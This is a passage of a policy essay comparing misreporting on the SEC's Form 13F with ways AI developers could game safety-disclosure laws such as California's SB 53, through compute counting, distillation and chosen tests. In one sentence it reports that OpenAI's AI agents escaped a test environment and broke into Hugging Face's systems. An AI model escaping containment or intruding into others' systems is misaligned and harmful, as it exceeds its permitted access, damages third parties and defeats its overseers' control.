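Cao and colleagues tested whether omissions were intentional by comparing the corrected holdings with the same manager's other holdings. Stocks left out by accident should perform no better or worse afterwards than stocks reported correctly. From the end of the quarter to the correction, the corrected holdings had an abnormal return equivalent to 9.1% a year on the four-factor model. The managers' other holdings also did well, however, and the difference was about 4 percentage points a year.

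The gap was much wider during the period between the original filing and the correction, when only the misreported holdings were still unknown to the public. The table gives average abnormal returns for that period in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per day. Quick corrections are those that managers filed in the same calendar quarter as the original form.

| Method and group | Corrected holdings | Same managers' other holdings | Difference |
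|---|---|---|---|
| Four-factor model, all corrections | 18.5 | 4.7 | 13.8 |
| Four-factor model, quick corrections | 42.2 | 10.6 | 31.6 |
| Comparison with similar stocks, all corrections | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Comparison with similar stocks, quick corrections | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The authors expected quick corrections to show the largest effect because private information soon goes out of date, and the results matched that expectation. For corrections filed more than two quarters after the original form, the four-factor model showed no significant difference.

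The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. The four-factor model gives a difference of 13.8 basis points a day for all corrections. The comparison with similar stocks gives less than one basis point, which is only weakly significant. Agarwal and colleagues used the same two methods on confidential holdings and got results of similar size from both.

The four-factor figure for quick corrections also looks too high. The corrected holdings earned 5.2 basis points a day before the original filing and 42.2 between the filing and the correction, but only 7.1 over the two periods together. If these were simple averages over time, the second period would have to be shorter than five days, but the sample excludes corrections made that soon. The model probably produced extreme values because, in some cases, it had to estimate the influence of four factors from very few days of trading.

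### How many errors were deliberate?

Some of the evidence is hard to explain as carelessness. The four-factor returns were highest when the original form had implied the wrong direction of trade, such as a sale when the fund had bought more of the stock. Stocks that managers had left out or under-reported tended to do better than their other holdings, while stocks they had wrongly listed and later removed did worse. An informed manager who wanted to mislead would produce this pattern. However, the difference for removed stocks was not significant when returns were compared with those of similar stocks.

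Sales provide weaker support for the theory than purchases do. When funds had been reducing a position, the corrected holdings did not do significantly worse than the others. Cao and colleagues suggest that funds often sell because they need cash, or that they bet against a company through short positions, which Form 13F omits. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory difficult to refute. The results on overstated holdings have also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, which the authors summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Strategic Use of Form 13F Restatements by Hedge Funds*, holdings that managers corrected to zero showed no significant abnormal return. The authors called this unsurprising, since a manager who no longer owns a stock has little reason to hide bad news about it. In the 2025 version, the four-factor model shows a significant effect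 for those holdings.

Honest errors could also explain the high returns before corrections, and the paper's test can't exclude this. The sample includes only errors that managers corrected, which may differ from those nobody noticed. In 2010 the SEC's Inspector General found that errors tended to go undetected unless an alert reader called the agency, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Readers probably look harder at stocks that are rising fast or in the news. If so, honest errors in those stocks would be corrected sooner, and the holdings would show high returns before the correction. This would not easily explain the poor returns on stocks that managers had listed by mistake.

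Company news does little to separate the two explanations. If funds were hiding purchases until private information became public, the misreported companies should have made more unexpected announcements before the correction than the funds' other holdings. They did not when all restatements were counted. Among quick corrections, misreported companies averaged 0.49 such announcements and the funds' other holdings averaged 0.45, a very small difference.

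Cao and colleagues also found that funds with larger portfolios, more trading and larger flows of client money were more likely to file restatements. They take this as a sign that the restatements were strategic, because they assume honest errors would be unrelated to these characteristics. But a fund with more positions and more trades has more chances to make a mistake. They found no link between restatements and a fund's age, which is better evidence for their view because it suggests that inexperienced staff were not the main cause.

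If misreporting was profitable, the gains should also have appeared in the returns on the whole portfolio. The study therefore compared the return on each fund's true holdings over the following quarter with the return on the holdings it had first reported. The true holdings did better by an average of 0.03 percentage points a month, which was not statistically significant. Honest errors would also average out to about zero. Funds whose true holdings had outperformed the reported ones went on to earn between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points a month more than funds whose true holdings had done worse. That suggests some of the funds were skilled, but skilled managers' reports can also contain honest errors.

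Together, the results make it likely that some managers misreported on purpose, but they aren't enough to estimate how many did or to show that any particular form was deliberately false. The number could be higher than the restatements suggest, because a manager who misreports on purpose may never correct the form.

Restatements were less common among funds that the SEC had recently refused confidential treatment, and among funds whose past forms investors had downloaded more often from the SEC's database. Cao and colleagues conclude that scrutiny discourages misreporting. It may also have made honest managers more careful, which would be just as useful to readers. But managers under scrutiny may instead have made as many errors as before and corrected fewer of them to avoid drawing attention, a possibility that can't be ruled out by counting corrections.

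### Who checked the forms?

For most of this period, nobody at the SEC was responsible for checking Form 13F. When Congress created the form, it expected the agency to make extensive use of the data, but the Inspector General reported in 2010 that no division or office carried out "any regular or systematic review" of the form. None had the authority to review it, so none considered this part of its job. The exception was requests for confidential treatment, which gave staff a reason to look.

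The public did much of the checking instead. The Center for Public Integrity describes one SEC paralegal who, at the height of the filing season, took about two dozen calls a week from graduate students, researchers, investors and bankers who had spotted problems. Fixing an error could take "many months", since the same mistake sometimes ran through several quarters or years of forms. Outside readers could catch a misplaced decimal point or a missing page, but they were unlikely to catch a wrong but plausible number because they couldn't see the manager's actual portfolio.

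Penalties were rare. Cao and colleagues mention one well-known case, Quattro Global Capital, which paid $100,000 for failing to file over an extended period. They found no penalty connected with a restatement. But they note that the SEC could still investigate old filings, so a manager who misreported took some risk.

The SEC stepped up enforcement against missing forms in 2024. On 17 September, it announced settlements with 11 managers that had failed to file Form 13F (SEC, 2024). Nine agreed to pay a total of more than $3.4 million. Individual penalties ranged from $175,000 to $725,000, according to National Law Review's *Firms Fails to File 13Fs, Fines Follow* (2024). One manager had to make more than 50 late filings, equivalent to more than 12 years of quarterly forms.

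According to JD Supra, the nine managers that paid penalties had each filed their whole backlog at once. A sudden batch of old forms is easy to notice, although the settlements don't establish that the SEC found the managers this way. The other two managers reported their own failures and paid no penalty, so a manager who discovers missing forms has a good reason to contact the SEC before filing them.

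Even the largest of these penalties is less than the $1 million that Larch would save by keeping one purchase secret. The charges also concerned the easiest violation to prove, since the SEC only had to show that a manager above the threshold had not filed. The SEC did not accuse any of these managers of filing a Form 13F with false figures.

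## Why do firms withhold information, and would AI developers behave like investment managers?

Many of the gaps that managers used in Form 13F were legal. In economic theory, legal gaps might not matter under strict conditions, because if readers assume the worst about anything a filer leaves out, the filer gains nothing by leaving it out. When some of those conditions fail, simple algebra shows how many firms will stay silent.

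### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many it holds and can disclose the number at no cost. The seller can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later, but can be vague or say nothing. If the box held three apples, the seller would gain by stating that it held at least three. The buyer should therefore take silence to mean that the box is empty, and "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller can do no better than give the true number, even with no competitors and no hope of repeat business.

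Paul Milgrom published the same result independently in the same year. Economists call it unraveling, because silence becomes less attractive step by step. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) works through the steps for companies whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The same scale can represent the safety of AI developers' models, from 0 for the most dangerous to 1 for the safest. Suppose customers pay each developer an amount equal to the safety they expect of its model.

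If no developer discloses, customers pay each one the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing its results. Those that remain silent are between 0 and 0.5, so customers pay them only 0.25. Developers above 0.25 then gain by publishing too, which lowers the payment for silence to 0.125. This continues until every developer above 0 has a reason to publish.

A law against lying would be enough if markets worked this way, but they often don't. Restaurants, for example, have usually not published their hygiene reports until a regulator made them, according to *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010). The review says unraveling requires that disclosure be free, that sellers know their own quality, and that quality have a single dimension. Buyers must also draw the right conclusion from silence and be willing to pay more for any improvement.

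The condition about buyers is doubtful for catastrophic AI risk. A company that buys a coding assistant would suffer almost none of the harm if the same model helped a stranger make a weapon, so it has little reason to pay less when the developer says nothing about weapons. A regulator may well draw the right conclusion from that silence, but the state laws don't let it fine a developer for an omission those laws permit.

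### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a fixed cost of disclosure is enough to stop the unraveling. The cost might be the expense of verifying the information or the value of what rivals learn from it. Smith derives the result in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

Call the cost c, and let T be the quality below which developers stay silent. The silent developers are spread evenly between 0 and T, so customers pay them T/2. A developer of quality x receives x − c if it discloses. A developer exactly at the cut-off gains equally from either choice, which gives

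T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.2, the cut-off is 0.4, so 40% of developers say nothing and customers pay each of them 0.2. A developer at 0.39 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with 0.19. A developer at 0.01 also receives 0.2, even though its model is far more dangerous. Halving the cost halves the number of silent developers, and if the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

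This doesn't settle whether a law should force the silent group to report. Dranove and Jin cite Boyan Jovanovic, who showed in 1982 that if cost is the only reason for silence, compulsory disclosure costs society more than it is worth. But his argument concerns trade between sellers and buyers, and it is much weaker when the people at risk are neither.

### When a firm might not know its own quality

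Firms can also withhold information when disclosure is free. In a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985, some firms have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none. Firms with bad news can then stay silent and pass for firms with no news.

Let p be the share of developers that don't know their quality. Since these developers are no better or worse than average, their expected quality is 0.5. The others know their quality and stay silent if it is below T, so those who stay silent have an average quality of T/2. Customers can't tell the two groups apart and pay the average across both. At the cut-off, that payment must equal T:

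T = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p)T]

The denominator is the total share of developers that stay silent. Multiplying out gives (1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, and the positive solution is

T = √p / (1 + √p).

| Share of developers that know their quality | Cut-off T | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | None |
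| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

When 80% of developers know their model's quality, a developer whose very dangerous model has a quality of 0.05 can stay silent and receive 0.31. A developer that has not tested its model receives the same 0.31, although its expected quality is 0.5. Even if only one developer in a hundred lacks information, the cut-off for staying silent is 0.09, and nine out of ten silent developers are withholding what they know.

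Investment managers know what they own, so ignorance can't explain why they hid holdings. Smith makes the same point about companies that redact contracts in their SEC filings, and suggests that Dye's model fits drug companies better, since outsiders can't tell when trial results have arrived. AI developers resemble drug companies in this respect. A developer may not know whether its model could help someone design a pathogen, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the developer has found out.

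### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A law can forbid developers from hiding test results, but they still decide which tests to run. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all the findings. They credit the point to Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, who published it in 1985, and to Steven Shavell.

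This effect can be strong. Suppose, as in the example above, that half of all developers test their models and disclosure is voluntary, so the cut-off is 0.414. A developer that tests will find a result above the cut-off 59% of the time, publish it and receive 0.707 on average. Otherwise, it says nothing and receives 0.414. Its average payment is 0.586, compared with 0.414 for a developer that doesn't test, so a test is worth about 0.17.

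Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every result, and they all obey. Customers then know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they no longer suspect it of hiding a bad result and pay it 0.5. A developer that tests is paid its true quality, which also averages 0.5. Testing therefore doesn't raise a developer's average payment, and a developer with no other reason to test won't pay for a test.

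The fall to zero depends on the assumption that payment rises in direct proportion to quality. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses a richer model, in which a firm can adjust its price to what it learns. Testing then keeps some value under a disclosure duty, but always less than under voluntary disclosure. Either system can be better for the public, since voluntary disclosure produces more tests but lets firms hide the bad results. This trade-off would disappear if the government could also regulate testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

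Less testing isn't always harmful. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much reason to gather information, and that they should have to disclose what they find. However, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that requiring disclosure doesn't give the best outcome if sellers know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers usually do, because they have watched the model during training. A developer that already suspects a bad result has the most to lose from testing if it must publish what it finds.

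Developers also test models for their own purposes, such as fixing faults and satisfying customers, so a disclosure duty would not end testing. Developers would be most likely to drop tests whose findings matter mainly to outsiders, such as tests for catastrophic misuse.

Stricter enforcement of disclosure rules can discourage firms from testing for safety problems. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model an agency that inspects firms for hidden safety problems and fines those that concealed them. If the agency finds nothing, the public becomes more confident in a silent firm, even one that never tested. Across most of their model, tougher enforcement therefore reduces both concealment and testing. In one of their examples, the public does best when the agency leaves some concealment undetected, because otherwise there would be no testing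 in one market.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) raises the same concern about AI laws. If a developer has to report only when it assesses risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the developer gains by skipping them or making them less rigorous. The state laws' duty to send internal-use summaries is open to this objection.

### What a partial mandate leaves free

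These disclosure models treat quality as a single number, but an AI model can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. A rule that covers only some hazards lets the developer choose how to handle the others and what to disclose about them, much as Form 13F requires investment managers to report shares they own but not their short positions.

Dranove and Jin review theoretical work showing that firms may respond to a partial mandate by investing in the aspects of quality they must disclose and neglecting the rest. Suppose a developer has 100 days of safety work to spend and splits them equally between cyberattack and biological weapons risks. A new law requires it to publish only its cyber results. If it moves 30 days from biology to cyber, its published results will improve, but no report will show the effect on its biological safeguards, and the model may be more dangerous overall.

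A filer can also improve a mandated figure without improving what it is supposed to measure. Dranove and Jin mention that hospital report cards may have encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. An AI developer could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A statement that a model is "below the threshold" is a pass/fail result, and it is the same whether the model is far below the threshold or just under it. Each large developer also sets its own threshold under the state laws.

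### How AI developers differ from investment managers

Investment managers and AI developers both know more than the people who read their reports, and both can choose some of what they reveal. Most of the differences between them make it easier for developers to game reporting rules, so the evidence from Form 13F is more likely to understate the problem among developers than to exaggerate it.

Safety findings are easier to game than share counts because they depend partly on judgment. A share count is either right or wrong, and an inspector with access to a manager's records could check it. Grossman distinguished between a diamond seller who states a stone's weight and a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A statement that a model gives beginners "little help" with a biological weapon falls between the two. The test scores are facts,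 but the conclusion depends on who the beginners were, how long they had and how much help counts as little. A developer can choose the most favorable reading at each point without writing anything false.

Having few filers would make AI reporting rules easier to enforce in one way and harder in others. Thousands of managers file Form 13F, while perhaps a dozen companies train models large enough for the state laws to cover. A small, expert office could read every report from a dozen companies closely, as the SEC never did with Form 13F, and this would make gaming harder. But the research on Form 13F found suspicious patterns by comparing huge numbers of filings, and a dozen developers sending quarterly summaries would produce only 48 a year. One evasive developer could also account for much of the total risk, whereas a handful of abusers among thousands of managers can do only limited damage.

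Competition among so few companies may not force disclosure either. *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2009) finds that when disclosure is costly, two competing sellers disclose less than they would as a cartel. Developers also share a reputation. Dranove and Jin note that even makers of less harmful cigarettes had reason to keep quiet about long-term harm, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. For the same reason, the safest AI developer might hesitate to publish a finding that makes all advanced models look dangerous.

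Gaming disclosure rules is considerably easier for AI developers than for investment managers, because hidden risks don't come to light over time the way hidden holdings do. Managers eventually disclosed many of the positions they had hidden, and market prices showed how those positions had performed, so Cao and colleagues could test whether the managers' errors looked deliberate. Suppose a developer hides a finding that its model has a 2% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance that five years will pass without one is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so the developer will probably look just as responsible as one that had nothing to hide. Outsiders can find some problems by testing a model after its release, but they can't test one that the company uses only internally.

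Disclosure can also help people misuse AI. A manager who reveals a purchase may lose money to imitators, but a developer that explains how its safeguards failed may show attackers how to get past them. Arnold and Llerena accept that such worries are real but also stress the value of public scrutiny. Even an honest developer should therefore withhold some details from the public, and other developers can use the same reason as an excuse. Dye's arithmetic applies here too, because Smith notes that the uninformed firms in the model could equally be firms that know their quality but can't credibly communicate it. If 20% of developers stay silent for genuine security reasons unrelated to how safe their models are, any other developer below 0.31 can hide among them. Unless someone can check those reasons, gaming is easier for AI developers than for investment managers.

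The motives differ as well. Managers mainly wanted to hide good news, since copying and front-running would have cost them most on their best investments. Verrecchia's model does not capture this because it assumes the same cost for every firm, which Smith says critics often question. Developers have a similar reason to protect successful techniques from rivals, but they also have reasons to hide bad news about safety, which could lead to lawsuits, stricter regulation or a delayed release. Some findings, such as a high score on a hacking test, may impress investors but alarm regulators. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argues that firms have reason to say nothing when they are unsure what their audience wants.

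Bad news about an AI model also stays embarrassing for longer than a trade needs to stay secret. A manager who has finished buying a stock no longer needs secrecy and may even gain when imitators push up the price. A developer may never gain by revealing that it released a model despite a worrying test. Developers are therefore less likely to correct the record voluntarily, and a rule that relies on later corrections will work less well for AI than it did for Form 13F.

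### Why developers sometimes publish bad news

Developers do publish damaging facts even when no law clearly requires it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena think the state reporting laws arguably did not cover the incident. A developer that cared only about how safe its models looked in the short term would have had little reason to disclose it.

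Corporate managers are also more open than the simple models predict. Smith cites research by Jeremy Bertomeu, Paul Ma and Iván Marinovic, who found that these models can't explain how often companies forecast bad news about themselves. In the models, managers care only about the current share price, but real managers may also want a reputation for candor, or fear that investors will sue if bad news comes out late. Both motives could matter to AI developers, which depend on the trust of governments and large customers and may want credit for frankness the next time something goes wrong.

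The OpenAI case is evidence against the assumption that developers will hide whatever they can. But Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway, so OpenAI may have had to choose between explaining the incident itself and waiting for someone else to do it. Outsiders also see only the bad news that developers publish, not what they withhold, so a few striking admissions can't show how often developers are this open.

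Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, developers that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A mandatory rule would reduce this disadvantage by requiring the same facts from developers that are less open.

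## Which developers and models should have to report?

A mandatory rule can hold open and evasive developers to the same standard only if it covers both. A developer outside the rule files nothing, so readers don't have even an incomplete report to question. Ziosi lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. So far, lawmakers have relied mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure is less objective than it looks, because the total depends on what the developer counts.

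### How to count training compute

The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active ones.

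Suppose an invented developer, Hazel, trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The total is

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is 10% below the 10²⁶ line in SB 53. Hazel then spends another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the better attempts. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is over the line.

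Hazel could still dispute what counts as reinforcement learning. Suppose it used 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations to generate the attempts, most of which it threw away, and 0.6 × 10²⁵ to adjust the model. Suppose it also used 1 × 10²⁵ to run an older model that wrote practice texts for the new one.

| What Hazel counts | Total operations | Over the 10²⁶ line? |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run only | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
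| Also the adjustments during reinforcement learning | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also the attempts at tasks | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Also the practice texts | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

SB 53 has no rule on whether to include the attempts or the practice texts. Including the attempts is the more natural reading, since there is no reinforcement learning without them. The EU AI Act is clearer about practice texts, because one of its recitals lists the generation of synthetic data as part of training compute.

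A regulator can check the total against the hardware. If Hazel used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed on average, the original run would have taken about 130 days. If the logs showed 200 days, the developer would need to explain the difference. This check works only if the regulator can see the logs and the rule defines which jobs count toward the model's total.

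### Distillation and split training runs

A developer can also keep a capable model below the line through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If Hazel has a large model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, it could use that model's answers to train a smaller one with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula, training the smaller model takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the SB 53 line, although it may have much of the larger model's ability. Hazel could release the small model and keep the large one for its own use.

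The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, but SB 53 has no such clause.

Splitting training between companies can create another gap in reporting. Suppose one company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it to another, which adds 4 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "frontier developer" as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Neither company has used that much, so on that reading nobody has to report on the model, even though its total compute exceeds the threshold.

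The two companies might even have the same owner. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control) but has no equivalent wording for their compute. A court might well treat two subsidiaries with a shared training plan as one developer, but a clear rule would be better than leaving the question to litigation.

### Anthropic's models below the line

A leading developer can fall below the threshold without any such arrangement. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A LessWrong post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the article as adding that many used "considerably less". According to the post,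 Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't leave out the later stages of training.

Kaplan wrote "most", and a reply to the post by Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. One model above it is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Anthropic already accepts that SB 53 applies to it.

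However, a covered company may have many models below the threshold, and SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models. The law also limits the internal-use summaries to risks from a developer's "frontier models". If Hazel releases ten models in a year and three are above the threshold, SB 53 requires transparency reports for only those three, even if one of the other seven is the best hacking model on the market.

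Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models below 10²⁶ operations to avoid SB 53. Cheaper training is useful regardless of the law, and the company already publishes safety reports on its models. But a mandatory rule should work for developers that would not report voluntarily.

The bill's history suggests that lawmakers could have avoided this gap. In September 2025, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed several changes that had narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. One excluded foundation models (general models that developers adapt to many tasks) below the compute threshold, so an earlier version had covered more of a regulated company's models.

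Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which models a compute threshold covers, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they used. When a developer releases a model without a transparency report, readers can't tell whether the developer was exempt or broke the law.

This problem will get worse as training becomes more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* generally approves of SB 53 but warns that a fixed compute threshold will become a poorer measure of the capability it was meant to capture. It cites a common estimate that training efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 3.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and with 10²⁵, the EU's lower threshold, in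 about four and a half. Estimates for language models have shown even faster gains.

### Four ways to trigger a duty

Compute is one of several possible triggers. The table compares it with the alternatives.

| Trigger | How easy is it to measure? | How easy is it to avoid? | How soon does it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly easy, given chip logs and a counting rule | Fairly easy, through distillation, split runs or selective counting | Within a few years, as capable models need less compute |
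| Revenue or research spending | Revenue is easy; research spending needs a definition | Revenue is hard to hide, but a lab can have none; partners can carry some of the spending | Slowly for leading companies, though a fixed line also catches more ordinary ones |
| Measured capability | Hard, and the developer usually runs the tests | Easy if the developer chooses the tests | Slowly, if someone keeps replacing tests that have become too easy |
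| Company-wide duty once any of these is met | As easy as the easiest trigger the company meets | Hard, since the company must stay below every line | Slowly, since one outdated line doesn't release the company |

Revenue has the advantage that accountants already measure it. In July 2025, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test of $100 million to SB 53's compute test to avoid overburdening small startups, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product on the market. A lab like that could train an extremely capable model and still have only the duties of a smaller developer.

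Research spending would catch such a lab. The main worry is that any fixed threshold soon becomes too low. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A threshold of $500 million a year would just have missed Anthropic in 2023. It would now catch the company within about five days, along with many firms that do nothing dangerous. It is better for a reporting rule to cover too many firms than too few, because a regulator can excuse a harmless firm but may never hear of a dangerous developer that doesn't have to file.

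A rule based on spending has to define what counts, though, because a developer might rent its chips from a partner in exchange for shares, or describe research as serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among uses such as serving customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, with an independent auditor to verify the figures. The disclosures are meant to slow AI development, but the same figures, such as the 64% of compute that goes to capabilities research in their example, could trigger a reporting duty. If the trigger were the company's total research compute, Hazel would gain nothing by splitting one training run into two.

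Capability is closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to measure. Requiring developers to report once a model scores above a set level on a hacking test can discourage them from testing, just as requiring them to publish results can. Developers may also set up the test so that a strong model looks weak, for example by giving the model too little time or poor tools.

Pretraining loss is one candidate that avoids some of these problems. It measures how well a model predicts text after its original training run, before reinforcement learning. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve science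 problems. A reporting rule based on loss alone would therefore miss dangerous abilities that appeared late in training.

The European Commission can individually designate a model below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it, considering factors such as benchmark results and number of users. This lets the Commission cover models that the threshold misses, but only if it knows about them.

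When a developer's own assessments trigger the report, it can avoid reporting by declining to test. Regulators could close this loophole by requiring developers above a low compute or spending threshold to run a fixed set of tests chosen by the regulator. A high score on any of these tests could then trigger the full reporting duty.

Lawmakers can also use a ranking instead of a fixed threshold. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* describes a bill from December 2026 that targets the five fastest-moving labs and would require monthly safety reports with independent verification. A top-five rule doesn't need updating as labs advance, but it exempts the sixth lab even if its models are dangerous. To rank the labs, the state would also need reliable figures from labs that have a reason to understate their progress to stay out of the top five.

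### Should the rule cover companies instead of models?

The best-known case for regulating companies rather than individual models is Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They suggest triggers such as a company's total spending on AI research and development, instead of the compute used for a single model. One reason they give is that developers constantly update models and combine them with other software, so it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. A company is easier to identify and usually stays the same from year to year.

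They also argue that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves. Poor security can expose all its models to theft, and weak oversight of its researchers affects models it never releases. A report on one finished model is unlikely to reveal either problem. This argument has become stronger as companies use AI to build AI, since the most important system may be a changing collection of internal models.

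A proposed California ballot measure takes this approach (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). It would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined as those that do substantial AI research in the state and meet thresholds of scale.

The most serious objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model without a leading lab's research budget, by distilling a larger model, modifying one whose weights are public, or training a specialized model on biological data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) was generally sceptical of thresholds based on a developer's broad characteristics, such as its number of employees. It described compute as the most attractive cost-based measure for now, preferably combined with other measures.

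Companies can also object that a company-wide duty is wasteful. A firm that trains one frontier model may also train hundreds of small ones to filter spam or transcribe speech, and nobody would benefit from a full report on each. Reviewers who have to read hundreds of reports may miss an important one.

A company-wide duty that starts when any trigger is met can withstand both objections. A dangerous model from a small company can still trigger the duty by its compute or its test results. For the spam filter, the company could file one line in an annual list, giving the model's purpose, its compute and the reason it doesn't need a full report. This would put the company's reasons on record, and an inspector could check a few entries.

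California may go further. In November 2026, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the rules covered every company, none could avoid them by staying below a threshold. But if thousands of companies had to send full reports, the state could end up like the SEC, which collected thousands of Forms 13F that no one was assigned to check. Short reports from many companies and full reports from a few would be easier to use.

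### What happened at other thresholds

Companies respond to reporting thresholds. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, larger US listed companies have had to pay an auditor to examine their internal financial controls. For many years, a company could avoid this by keeping its public float, the value of the shares held by outsiders, below $75 million. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some small companies seemed to stay small on purpose. Compared with similar firms, they invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also announced more bad news, which would have helped keep their share price down.

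An AI developer is unlikely to give up a much better model to avoid writing a report. But a developer planning a model at 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations would lose very little by trimming it to 0.99 × 10²⁶, and would lose nothing by choosing a counting method that gives a lower total. Avoidance is therefore most likely among models near the threshold, and regulators should be suspicious if many developers report totals just below it.

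Regulators have also moved thresholds, usually after asking how much of the market they would still see. In July 2020, the SEC proposed raising the Form 13F threshold from $100 million to $3.5 billion, roughly in line with the growth of the US stock market since 1975. About 4,500 managers, nearly nine in ten filers, would have stopped reporting, but the SEC would still have seen more than 90% of the value of the holdings. Companies and investors objected strongly, and the SEC abandoned the plan.

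One reason for the opposition was that the missing tenth was not a random sample. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, noted that the public would lose sight of about $2.3 trillion in assets. A $1 billion activist fund is tiny relative to the market, but it may be a small company's most important shareholder.

US regulators used similar reasoning in April 2026, when they proposed a higher threshold for Form PF, a confidential report that advisers to hedge funds and other private funds must file. They estimated that nearly half of the filers would no longer have to file, while the form would still cover more than 90% of the assets. The share of assets covered is a sensible test for Form PF because regulators use the form to watch for risks to the whole financial system, and a fund usually has to be large, or to have borrowed heavily, before its failure threatens other institutions.

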